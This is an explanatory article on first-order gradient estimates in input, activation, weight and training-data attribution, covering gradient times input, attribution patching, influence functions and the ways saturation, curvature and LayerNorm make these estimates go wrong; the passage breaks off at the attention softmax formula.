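# First-order gradient estimates in input, activation, parameter and training-data attribution, and where they break

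## Estimating the effect of a change from one gradient

In machine learning, attribution means tracing a model's output back to what produced it. That might be a word or pixel in the input, an activation (a number the network computes while processing the input), a weight (a number the network learned in training) or a training example. Researchers usually treat this as a counterfactual question, asking how the output would change if the item were different or absent.

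The direct way to measure the effect of a change is to make it, run the model and measure the new output. Such an exact intervention requires at least one run of the model, and changing a training example requires retraining. Large networks have billions of items to test, so people often estimate the effect instead. They compute a gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to a tiny change in each item, and multiply it by the size of the intended change. This linear, or first-order, estimate treats the output as changing along a straight line between the item's old and new values. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that methods for studying inputs, training data and internal components developed largely separately but use the same few techniques, including gradients.

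### The straight line and what it leaves out

Write f for the number of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and u for the list of quantities that might change. The gradient ∇f(u) is a list of the same length. Each entry is a partial derivative: the rate at which f rises as that one quantity rises and the others stay put. The step, δ, is the new value of u minus the old one. Then

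f(u + δ) − f(u) ≈ ∇f(u) · δ

The left side is the exact effect. The dot on the right means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. When only one quantity changes, every other entry of δ is zero, and the estimate is that quantity's derivative times its change.

Taylor's theorem supplies the missing part:

f(u + δ) − f(u) = ∇f(u) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + R

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature, or how fast the gradient changes. R is a remainder. The linearization error, meaning the exact effect of an intervention minus its linear estimate, is therefore ½ δᵀHδ + R. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, bound the size of the remainder by L₃‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the step and L₃ limits how fast the Hessian changes along it. When they estimated L₃ from three points along each step, the bound held in 82% of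 the cases they checked in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Halving the step halves the linear estimate, but it cuts the curvature term to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth. The linear estimate is therefore accurate for a short enough step wherever f is smooth and its gradient is not zero. Whether the steps people care about are short enough has to be measured.

The error in a gradient estimate can grow quickly with the size of the step. For example, f(u) = u² has a gradient of 2 at u = 1. A step of 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.20, and the true change is 0.21. Removing u by setting it to zero is a step of −1, for which the estimate is −2 and the true change is −1. Here H is 2 and R is zero, so the error is exactly δ², which is 0.01 for the first step and 1 for the second, which is ten times as long. For a step to u = −2, the estimate is −6, but the output rises by 3. The estimate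 can also be far too small, as when f is almost flat at the starting point (saturation) and changes only further along the step.

### Four things to change

The same formula covers all four kinds of attribution, but u stands for something different in each, so the amount of computation needed to check the estimate also differs. In the table, a forward pass is one run of the model from input to output.

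| What changes | Exact intervention | Cost | What stays the same | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input feature | Replace it with a reference value | One forward pass per feature | Weights and other features | The whole distance to the reference |
| Activation | Swap in its value from another prompt | One forward pass per activation and prompt pair | Weights, prompt and earlier computation | The difference between the two prompts |
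| Weight | Set it to zero | One evaluation of the model per weight | Other weights and the data | Minus the weight itself |
| Training-example weight | Retrain without the example | One training run per example | Other examples and the training recipe | From 1 to 0 |

For input features, the difficulty is choosing a reference value, because a pixel cannot simply be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual choices: zero, the population average, a sample from the training data, or a structured reference such as a blurred copy of the image. Each choice gives a different δ and so a different quantity to estimate. The step is often large. Changing a white pixel to black, for example, moves it across its entire range.

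For activations, the reference comes from the model itself. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of matched prompts: a clean prompt that shows the behaviour (the city is Barcelona, so the country is Spain) and a contrasting prompt that does not (Beijing, China). In activation patching, the experimenter reruns the clean prompt with one activation copied from the contrasting prompt and lets the later layers recompute. Attribution patching is the linear estimate of the resulting change. The length of the step depends on how differently the network responds to the two prompts. Zhang and Wang found one case where the step was too long for even the second-order term to help. In a 410-million-parameter model identifying which of two named people a sentence refers to, adding ½ δᵀHδ more than doubled the error.

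Zeroing a weight takes a step as long as the weight itself, so small weights get short steps. The experimenter does not retrain the model afterwards. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested every connection strength exactly in a model of the fruit fly's visual system, which was possible because the model has only 604 of them. Nobody can test each weight individually in a model with billions.

A training example is not a number inside the finished model, so *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives each example a weight that multiplies its contribution to the training loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. A weight of 1 includes the example in the dataset and a weight of 0 leaves it out. The function f runs the entire training procedure on the weighted data and measures the resulting model. The gradient of f with respect to the example weights is the influence function. Random differences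 in the model's initial parameters or the order of the data would also change the trained model, so *MAGIC* fixes both, and only the data can account for a change in the output.

Removing one example is the largest possible step on the scale from 0 to 1. But in the formulation used by Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, it removes only 1/N of the average loss over N examples, which is tiny for a large dataset. This small change then passes through every later update of the training run and can grow along the way.

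### One backward pass for every estimate

Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, for a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each neuron counts as a separate node at each token. Activation patching needs a forward pass for every node, which would take about 85 years at one pass per second for a single pair of prompts. Attribution patching scores all the nodes using two forward passes to get the steps and one backward pass to get the gradient.

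The backward pass can do this because of the order in which it applies the chain rule. The forward pass stores the intermediate values, and the backward pass then works from the output towards the input. To get the derivative at a node, it takes each node that this one feeds into, multiplies that node's already computed derivative by the local rate of change along the connection, and adds up the products. It reuses each derivative to calculate the earlier ones, so it doesn't have to differentiate any part of the network twice. By the time it reaches the input, it has also computed the derivative for every activation and weight on the way.

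The technique is called reverse-mode automatic differentiation, and the backpropagation used to train neural networks is a special case. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that the full gradient of a single output takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as much, however many inputs there are. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives the usual figure as four to five times. The technique needs extra memory because the stored values have to stay available until the backward pass has used them.

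The gradient of one output on one prompt estimates the effect of each change made separately. The sum of these estimates need not equal the effect of making the changes together. For example, let f = u₁u₂, with u₁ and u₂ both equal to 1. Setting either one to 0 changes f by −1, which matches the linear estimate exactly. Setting both to 0 also changes f by −1, but the two estimates add up to −2. The difference comes from the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, which testing one change at a time would not reveal.

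Estimating the effect of changing a training example requires differentiating through the training process, or through a formula used in its place, as well as through the finished model.

### What it means to track the truth

An estimate can be accurate by one measure and badly wrong by another, and papers differ in which measure they report. The least demanding measure is whether the estimate has the same sign as the actual change. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested this for sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in a model's activations that an auxiliary network learns so that only a few are active at once. They deleted one feature at a time in four language models. Where the deletion had any effect, the gradient predicted its sign in 91–97% of cases.

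Guo and colleagues also pushed activations in a real network along feature directions by varying amounts. As in the u² example, the estimate was less accurate for larger pushes. It was almost exact for small ones, but at five times the largest activation they had observed for a feature, the real effect per unit of push differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's magnitude for most features.

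Zhang and Wang measure the size of the error by taking the five components with the largest exact effects, averaging the absolute errors of their estimates and dividing by the range of the exact effects. For attribution patching, the result ranged from 7% to 69% across fourteen combinations of model and task, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another. An average over all components can also hide which ones account for most of the error. In a GPT-2 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80% of it.

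Many papers report the correlation between estimates and exact effects. Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when a plot of one list against the other is a rising straight line, −1 when it is a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so it equals 1 whenever the two lists have the same order, even if the gaps between values differ. A few very large effects can dominate Pearson correlation, while Spearman correlation gives the order of thousands of negligible effects as much weight as the order of the few large ones.

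Both can fall as the computation gets longer. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), linear estimates of how one feature affects another agreed less well with the measured effects as conversations grew from two turns to six. Similarly, for training data, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, removed subsets of the data, retrained, and computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss. For a model with 86 million parameters, the correlation was 0.99 over windows of 25 training steps, but over the full run it was 0.17–0.22, close to chance, even after they clipped the gradient to stop it overflowing.

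Neither correlation is affected by an error of scale. If f is the sum of the squares of several numbers, and each number is set to zero in turn, every estimate is exactly twice the true effect, but both correlations equal 1. Ilyas and Engstrom found a similar error when they plotted predicted against actual losses. They had to rescale the predictions of earlier methods to fit them on the same plot, but not their own.

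Sometimes none of this matters much, because the aim is only to find the few largest effects. The relevant measure is then recall, the share of the truly largest effects that also rank at the top of the estimated list. Kramár and colleagues use the linear estimate as a filter and then patch the top candidates exactly, so a false positive wastes only one forward pass. Missing a component with a large effect because its estimate is near zero is worse, since it may rank too low to ever be checked.

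### A wrong estimate or a different question

When an estimate disagrees with an experiment, linearization error is the natural explanation, but the estimate may also be for a different change than the one the experimenter made. In the earlier example of u² at u = 1, an experimenter might want to know the effect of moving u to its average value, say 0.5, which changes u² by −0.75. Setting u to zero instead changes it by −1. Correcting for curvature can't turn −1 into −0.75, because −1 is the exact effect of setting u to zero and contains no linearization error.

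Dhawan measured how much this matters in the fly model, using two exact interventions. One sets a connection's strength to zero, and the other replaces the current through the connection with its average over other stimuli. The same backward pass gives a linear estimate of the effect of either. The estimates for zeroing had Spearman correlations of 0.90 and 0.89 with the effects of actual zeroing for the two behaviours studied, but their mean correlation with the effects of replacement was only 0.126. Estimates built for replacement reached 0.872. The linear approximation was therefore decent, and the low correlation came almost entirely from comparing estimates for one intervention with the effects of the other.

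The mismatch did less harm to the search for the largest effects. Dhawan calculated the chance that a connection from the true top 20 scores higher than one from outside it, which was 0.970 for the matching estimates and 0.933 for the mismatched ones. These figures understate the harm, because the matching estimates placed about 13 of the true top 20 in their own top 20, while the mismatched ones placed about 10.

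Bae and colleagues draw the same distinction for training data, where it changes how a whole family of methods should be judged. Influence estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.999 with leave-one-out retraining for logistic regression, a simple classifier, but only 0.03 for a small neural network. They split the disagreement into five parts. Two are errors, one from linearization and the other from solving a large system of equations approximately. They call the other three gaps, because they reflect differences between what retraining measures and what the estimate measures. The gaps accounted for far more of the disagreement than the errors did.

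Bae and colleagues then defined what the estimate does approximate, the proximal Bregman response function. It gives the model that results from increasing the loss on one training example while staying close to the trained model's weights and predictions. For the small neural network, the estimate's Pearson correlation with this response was 0.974. They argue that this is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, which seems fair, since that only requires a list of examples to check. The estimate is little help for predicting what a model trained from scratch without the example would do.

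## Gradient times input and saturation

Gradient times input is the linear estimate for an input feature when the new value is zero. The score of feature i is its value multiplied by the partial derivative of the output:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Setting the feature to zero changes it by −xᵢ, so the linear estimate of the change in output is −aᵢ. The score aᵢ is therefore an estimate of how much the output falls when the feature is set to zero, and a negative score means an estimated rise.

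Gradient times input grew out of saliency maps, which Simonyan and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2013. A saliency map shows the size of the gradient at each pixel, without multiplying it by the pixel's value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with an investment example. An investor puts $100,000 into one investment and $1,000 into another, and the final capital is 1.05 times the first amount plus 10 times the second. The gradient is larger for the second investment, so the next dollar should go there. But the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000, and the second for $10,000. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these two amounts.

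In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) compared gradient times input with their own method, DeepLIFT, which measures each neuron's activation against its activation on a reference input. They noted that multiplying by the input made saliency maps much clearer, and that the result is a first-order Taylor estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. Clearer maps are weak evidence of better estimates. Ancona and colleagues point out that some of the sharpness may come from the original image, since it is one of the two factors being multiplied.

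### Zero as the reference

A feature whose value is zero always scores zero, however much the output depends on it. If 0 stands for black and 1 for white, the black pixels in an eye's pupil score zero even if they help a network recognise a face.

The meaning of zero also depends on how the programmer prepared the data. A pixel with value 0.2 and gradient 2 has a score of 0.4. If the programmer first subtracts the average pixel value, say 0.5, and adjusts the network to compensate, the pixel becomes −0.3 and its score −0.6. The network's output for the photograph is unchanged, but the score has changed sign. If the output is linear in that pixel, both scores are exactly right, the first for turning the pixel black and the second for turning it an average grey.

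Zero is a sensible reference for handwritten digits on a black background, where it means a blank image. It makes less sense for DNA, which networks usually take as input in the form of four numbers per position, with a 1 for the base present and 0 for the other three. Four zeros would mean that the position has no base. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, got sensible DeepLIFT results using either the background frequencies of the bases or shuffled copies of the sequence as the reference. Gradient times input can also use other references, because multiplying the gradient by xᵢ − rᵢ estimates the effect of moving the feature to any reference value rᵢ. This fixes the choice of intervention, but the linearization error remains.

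### When the function has gone flat

Let f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply from 0 and levels off near 1. Its gradient is 5e^(−5x). At x = 1, removing the feature lowers the output by 0.993, but gradient times input is 0.034, which is too small by a factor of about 29.

| x | Real fall in output when x goes to 0 | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.393 | 0.303 |
| 0.2 | 0.632 | 0.368 |
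| 0.5 | 0.918 | 0.205 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.0005 |

The estimate peaks at x = 0.2 and then shrinks while the real effect keeps growing, so saturation can reverse a ranking. If the output is f(x₁) + f(x₂), with x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 1, then x₂ has the larger effect but x₁ gets a score eleven times as high. Adding the second-order (curvature) term raises the estimate at x = 1 only to 0.118, because every derivative there contains the same small factor e^(−5). Recovering nine-tenths of the real effect takes eight terms of the Taylor series.

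In networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), the gradient can be exactly zero. A ReLU outputs max(0, z), so it is flat whenever its input z is negative. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

which, for inputs that are zero or above, is their sum capped at 1. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, the ReLU is off and both gradients are zero. Gradient times input is zero for x₁, yet removing x₁ takes the output from 1 to 0.

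Shrikumar and colleagues use a network of this kind in their 2017 paper, with both inputs equal to 1. Removing either input changes nothing, because the other is enough to reach the cap, but removing both takes the output to 0. They count this as a failure of both gradients and one-at-a-time removal. This criticism of the gradient seems too harsh, since a score of zero is correct for removing one input and wrong only for removing both.

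Gradient times input can also overstate an input's effect. In another of their examples, the output is max(0, x − 10). Just above the threshold, at x = 10.1, the gradient is 1 and the score is 10.1, but setting x to zero lowers the output by only 0.1. Just below the threshold, the score is zero, so a tiny change in x can make the score jump by about 10 while the output barely changes.

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built a small recurrent network by hand and saturated it on purpose. The network detects whether a string of letters contains any of four ordered pairs, such as an a somewhere before a b. It keeps counts of letters and pairs, and each addition to a count passes through tanh, an S-shaped function that is flat at both ends. As Hao pushed the additions further into the flat part, gradient times input fell to zero for every letter of the string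 accb, although the network's classifications did not change.

He also tested the scores on a less saturated version of the network by repeatedly deleting the highest-scoring letter until no pair remained. On average, the best possible strategy removes 42.7% of the string, and deleting letters at random removes 96.1%. Deleting based on gradient times input removed 65.7%, close to the 61.8% for scores measured by zeroing each letter, so linearization error explains little of its distance from the optimum in this case. A bigger problem is probably that a string can contain several pairs, so no single letter is essential.

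A second network gave the same answers but stored its position in a sequence of states instead of storing counts. On this network, gradient times input gave a nonzero score only to the last letter and needed 96.0%, no better than chance, while actual zeroing needed 52.6%. No one could have predicted from the answers alone which network the method would suit.

Trained networks show similar problems. In the 2016 DeepLIFT paper, a network had to recognise DNA sequences that contain both GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence shown, gradient times input missed GATA, while DeepLIFT found both patterns. This is only one sequence, and DeepLIFT's developers chose it, but they had planted the patterns, so the right answer was known.

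### A correct total with wrong parts

A ReLU network without biases (constants added inside a layer) has an attractive property: the gradient-times-input scores sum exactly to the output. Multiplying the whole input by a positive number α multiplies every neuron's input by α, which leaves each ReLU on or off as before. The output is therefore multiplied by α too:

f(αx) = αf(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to α and then setting α to 1 gives

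Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x)

Such a network outputs zero for an all-zero input, so the total is also the exact effect of removing all features together. With biases, the equality generally fails. In the threshold example, x scores 10.1 but the output is 0.1, and the bias of −10 accounts for the difference.

The sum says little about the individual scores. Consider this bias-free network at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3:

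f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The network x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes the smaller of its two inputs. When x₁ is 2 and x₂ is larger, the output is 2 and the ReLU is off, so the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Gradient times input gives scores of 2 and 0, which add up to the output. But setting x₂ to 0 reduces the output from 2 to 0, just as setting x₁ to 0 does, so the score of 0 for x₂ misses its whole effect.

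The effects of removing the inputs one at a time are 2 and 2, which sum to 4, but the output is 2. Scores that sum to the output must therefore get at least one removal wrong, however good the gradient is. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that scores from gradient times input and several related methods predict the effect of removing every group of features only if the model behaves linearly.

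They also measured how far real networks depart from this. For each input, they drew 100 random groups of features of a given size, set each group to zero and correlated the change in output with the sum of the group's scores. A shallow network that classified film reviews was so nearly linear that all the methods agreed, and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every group size. In a small tanh network for handwritten digits, gradient times input matched the effect of zeroing single pixels more closely than the other gradient-based methods. In Inception V3, a much deeper image classifier, all the gradient-based methods predicted even the sign of the effect poorly.

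### Gradient shattering

Depth causes a separate problem called gradient shattering, in which the gradients at two neighbouring inputs may be almost unrelated. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its gradient changes abruptly at the boundaries between pieces, where a neuron switches on or off. Each extra layer can divide the pieces further.

A small construction shows how bad this can get. On the interval from 0 to 1, the function

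t(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding its output into another copy gives two peaks, and ten copies in a row give 512 peaks, made of 1,024 straight pieces with a slope of either 1,024 or −1,024. The output never leaves the range from 0 to 1. At x = 0.7 the output is 0.8, so removing x lowers it by 0.8, but gradient times input is about 717. At x = 0.701 the score is about −718.

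Saturation makes the gradient too small because the function is flat nearby. In this example the function is steep nearby, but it changes direction so often that the changes cancel out over a longer step. Trained networks are far less extreme, but the maps that Ancona and colleagues computed for Inception V3 still look speckled, with neighbouring pixels getting very different scores. Maps made by covering parts of the image with grey patches were smoother, though a patch covers many pixels and would smooth the map in any case.

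### Changing the map without changing the picture

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, looked for tiny changes to an image that would rearrange its attribution map. Starting from 512 photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly, they adjusted the pixels in up to 300 small steps, choosing each step to alter the map as much as possible. They kept every pixel within a small distance of its original value and accepted only images that the classifier still gave the same label.

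The altered photographs looked the same to people, and the classifier's confidence hardly changed, but the maps changed drastically. For one photograph of a trailer truck, the experimenters moved the highlighted region to a cloud above the truck. Even random changes disturbed the maps. The largest ones tested left less than 30% overlap, on average, between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the change.

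Ghorbani and colleagues tested plain gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a reference), and found integrated gradients the hardest to attack. They did not test gradient times input, but a small change to the image barely changes the input factor, so a large rearrangement of the gradient should carry over to the product.

They trace the effect to curvature. For a small change δ to the image,

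∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ

where H is the Hessian, the same matrix that appears in the linearization error. A linear model has H = 0, so its gradient is the same everywhere and nobody can attack it. With curvature, many tiny changes can add up. Suppose the output is g(w · x), where w is a list of weights and g is a smooth curve. The gradient is then w · g′(w · x). Moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes w · x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If w has length 1 and its d entries are equal in size, that sum is √d, or about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

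In this simple model, the gradient can change a lot, but every entry changes by the same factor, so the ranking of the pixels stays the same. Rearranging the map requires several neurons with different weights, whose slopes change by different amounts. In a ReLU network, H is zero except at the creases, so the gradient changes only when the input crosses a crease. To find their attacks on such networks, Ghorbani and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with a smooth approximation, and the resulting images also worked against the original network.

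They stress that both maps can be correct, since each describes the network's sensitivity to tiny changes at its own input. This is a fair defence of the gradient as a measure of sensitivity, but it helps less if the scores are supposed to estimate the effect of removing a feature. If an imperceptible change to the image hardly moves the output, whether or not the feature has been removed, then it hardly changes the effect of removing that feature, and two very different scores cannot both be good estimates of that effect.

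### Tokens have no small steps

Unlike a pixel, which can be made slightly darker, a token can't be changed by a small amount. A language model looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table, and the gradient describes how the output responds to tiny changes in those numbers. Almost all such changes produce a list that matches no token. Linear estimates are guaranteed to become accurate for short steps, but the smallest possible edit to a text changes a whole token, so the guarantee may never apply.

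The usual score for a token is the dot product of its embedding with the gradient, which adds up gradient times input over all the numbers in the embedding. *ABLE* (2026), for example, uses it to score each token of a question by its effect on the log-probability of each answer, and then compares language models by their scores. The score estimates the effect of replacing the embedding with zeros, which is only one of several ways to remove a token:

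- Swapping the token for another one is a step from the old embedding to the new one, so the matching linear estimate is the gradient times that difference.
- Deleting it shortens the text and shifts the later tokens, which no change to a single embedding can reproduce. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define a token's influence by removal of this kind.
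- Averaging over the tokens that could have stood there, weighted by how likely the model considers each one, keeps the text's length. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use this definition.

All these steps are large, so curvature along the way can cause large errors, as *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) shows for masked tokens.

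Confident predictions are another source of saturation. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and its raw score (logit) for the right one is higher by 7, which gives that answer a probability of 0.9991. If removing a token would make the two logits equal, the log-probability of the right answer would fall by 0.69. But the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the gap is one minus the probability, or 0.0009, so even if the gap is linear in the token's embedding, the linear estimate of the fall is 7 × 0.0009, or about 0.006. Shrikumar and colleagues recommended in 2016 computing scores for the logits instead, which avoids this source of saturation. The scores then describe the effect on a logit, which may differ from the effect on the probability because the probability also depends on the other logits.

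In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) report the most direct recent test of gradient times input against token removal. They ranked the tokens of 1,000 passages by gradient times input, removed the top 5%, 10% and 20%, and recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct next word. They removed tokens in two ways, by setting the embedding to zero and by replacing it with the embedding of a padding token, which normally serves as filler. The table gives the average change on LAMBADA, a set of story passages whose last word is hard to guess without the full context. A more negative number means the removed tokens mattered more.

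| Model | Zeros, random tokens | Zeros, top-ranked tokens | Padding, random tokens | Padding, top-ranked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −0.26 | −1.28 | −0.41 | −1.61 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.23 | −1.12 | −0.34 | −1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.35 | −1.72 | −0.51 | −2.06 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.29 | −1.39 | −0.54 | −1.81 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.42 | −1.56 | −0.63 | −0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.29 | −1.70 | −0.25 | −0.51 |

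When the experimenters used zeros, the top-ranked tokens mattered about four to six times as much as random ones in every model, so the ranking is clearly informative despite the size of the step. With padding, the result held in the LLaMA and Qwen models, but in Gemma-3 1B the lead over random tokens shrank from 1.14 to 0.17. Every other attribution method in the comparison dropped to nearly the same level in that model, so the problem isn't specific to gradient times input. *ICE* (2026) likewise found, across seven models and six languages, that the measured faithfulness of gradient attributions depends on how the experimenter removes the tokens.

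These results support using gradient times input to find important tokens, but they don't show that its scores have the right size. Liu and colleagues multiplied the embedding and the gradient entry by entry and took the length of the resulting vector, rather than summing its entries as the dot product does. This length is never negative, so it cannot predict whether removing a token raises or lowers the output. If the only two products are 3 and −3, the linear estimate is zero, but the length is about 4.2. Multiplying by the embedding also didn't matter much. Ranking tokens by the gradient's length alone did slightly better in four of the six models when the experimenters zeroed the embeddings on LAMBADA.

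## Attribution patching, saturated attention and cancelling effects

The same estimate works inside a network, where the change is swapping one activation for another, called patching. Most of the research is on transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it. Attention heads copy information from one token's stream to another's, while neurons process each token separately. Patching shows which of these components matter for a given behaviour.

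### Two procedures

One of the clean prompts that Kramár and colleagues use is "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Jessica". The contrasting prompt has Ashley in place of the second Michael, so Michael could now be the one who gets the drink. To patch one attention head at one token, the experimenter takes four steps:

1. Run the contrasting prompt and save the head's output at that token.
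2. Run the clean prompt and record the metric, such as the log-probability of "Jessica".
3. Run the clean prompt again, overwrite the head's output with the saved one, and let all later layers recompute.
4. Subtract the clean metric from the patched one.

Every further component needs its own patched run. Attribution patching replaces all of these runs with one backward pass:

1. Run the contrasting prompt and save every activation.
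2. Run the clean prompt and save every activation.
3. Run a backward pass from the clean metric, which gives its gradient with respect to every activation.
4. For each component, subtract the clean activation a from the contrasting activation a′ and take the dot product with the gradient.

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a

Suppose a head outputs (2, −1) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 1) on the contrasting prompt, and the gradient is (0.8, −0.3). The difference is (−1.5, 2), so the estimate is −1.2 − 0.6 = −1.8. If the metric is a log-probability, patching the head should lower it by about 1.8.

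Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the method, calculates how much compute it saves on GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. On a prompt of 100 tokens, patching every head at every token takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, or about as much compute as four forward passes, since a backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass.

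Nanda copies activations in the opposite direction, from the clean prompt into the run on the contrasting prompt. The formula is the same with the roles swapped, but this intervention finds components that are sufficient for the right answer, whereas copying into the clean run finds components that are necessary. If either of two heads can supply the right name, restoring one in the contrasting run brings the name back, but corrupting one in the clean run does nothing. If the model needs both heads, corrupting one breaks the answer and restoring one doesn't help.

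The way estimates are averaged over prompt pairs can also make them differ from the true contribution. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, but they estimate it by averaging the absolute values of the estimated effects. If a component raises the metric by 2 on half the pairs and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its true contribution is 0 but its estimated contribution is 2, even if the estimate for each pair is exact. They average absolute values to reduce the chance of missing a component.

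### Connections between components

Patching a head shows that its output matters, but not which later components use it. To find out, researchers patch an edge, the connection from an earlier component to a later one. The residual stream is a sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so an experimenter can replace one term of the sum in the input to a single later component and leave the original in place for everything else. If the earlier component's output changes from e to e′, and v is the later component's input, the linear estimate is

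(e′ − e) · ∂f/∂v

One backward pass is still enough. When any term of the sum changes, v changes by the same amount, so all edges into a component share one gradient. This saves more computation for edges than for single components, because the number of edges grows with the square of the number of components.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) used these estimates to look for circuits, the small sets of connections, or edges, that carry out a task. Their method, edge attribution patching, ranks edges by the absolute value of the estimate and keeps the highest. They compared it with ACDC, an algorithm that patches edges one at a time and removes those with little effect, and judged both methods against circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Edge attribution patching did better on identifying names and on choosing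 a number greater than an earlier one, while ACDC did better on completing the documentation of a Python function.

Syed and colleagues checked how accurate the estimates were, because it is surprising that an approximation to patching should beat a method that really patches. On the documentation task, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531. The team concludes that the estimates make edges look about twice as important as they are, but the low slope comes from scatter, which halving every estimate would not fix. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. Here the correlation is about 0.52, so the spreads must be almost equal.

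For three edges with badly overestimated effects, the metric rose steeply at first as the activation moved gradually from its clean value to its contrasting one, then levelled off or fell. The initial slope therefore poorly predicted the effect of the whole step. All three edges started at the token embeddings, and the model never normally receives a blend of two embeddings as input. Circuit recovery depends only on how the edges are ranked, and the hand-made circuits are themselves imperfect, which may partly explain why recovery was good despite these errors.

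Attribution patching can also fail completely because of the choice of metric. KL divergence, the metric recommended for ACDC, measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. It is zero before any patch and can never be negative, so the unpatched model is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. The estimated effect of every component is therefore zero, even if patching it would change the output. Syed and colleagues used other metrics for this reason.

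### Why large components are harder

Nanda expected the linear estimate to work because a patch between two closely matched prompts should be a small change. A single head contributes one of many terms to the residual stream, so replacing its output barely changes the total. Replacing the whole stream at a token is a much larger change, and the estimate is less accurate there because LayerNorm rescales the stream to a fixed length before each layer.

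A stream with just two numbers shows the problem. Suppose LayerNorm rescales the stream to length 1 (ignoring its mean subtraction), and the metric is the first rescaled number minus the second. The clean stream is (1, 0) and the contrasting stream is (0, 1), so patching the whole stream takes the metric from 1 to −1, a change of −2. Stretching or shrinking the stream doesn't affect the rescaled numbers, so the gradient has no component along the stream's current direction. The estimate therefore includes the effect of adding the second number but not of removing the first, and comes to only −1. For a small patch that moves the stream from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), the estimate is −0.100 and the true change is −0.104.

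Nanda expected gradient estimates for patches to the residual stream near the final layer to be almost exact, because so little computation follows, but found that LayerNorm made them inaccurate. One possible fix is to treat the length LayerNorm divides by as a constant. In the two-number example this gives exactly −2, because both streams have length 1. Kramár and colleagues think this fix would probably help with whole streams in real models, where the clean and contrasting streams tend to have similar lengths but point in different directions.

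In GPT-2 Small, the estimates were poor for the residual stream and the first layer of neurons, but good for all other layer outputs, for head outputs and for the parts of heads. Nanda thinks the first layer of neurons acts mainly as an extension of the token embeddings. That would explain its poor result, since there is no reason for the model to behave smoothly between one token and another.

Some failures come from patching itself. If an answer depends on two facts together and the contrasting run lacks both, restoring only one has no effect. The linear estimate will also tend to be near zero, which correctly approximates the effect of the patch.

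### A query or key that feeds a saturated softmax

An attention head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token it can look at. The dot product of the query with a key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. With two tokens and scores s₁ and s₂, the weight on token 1 is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)))

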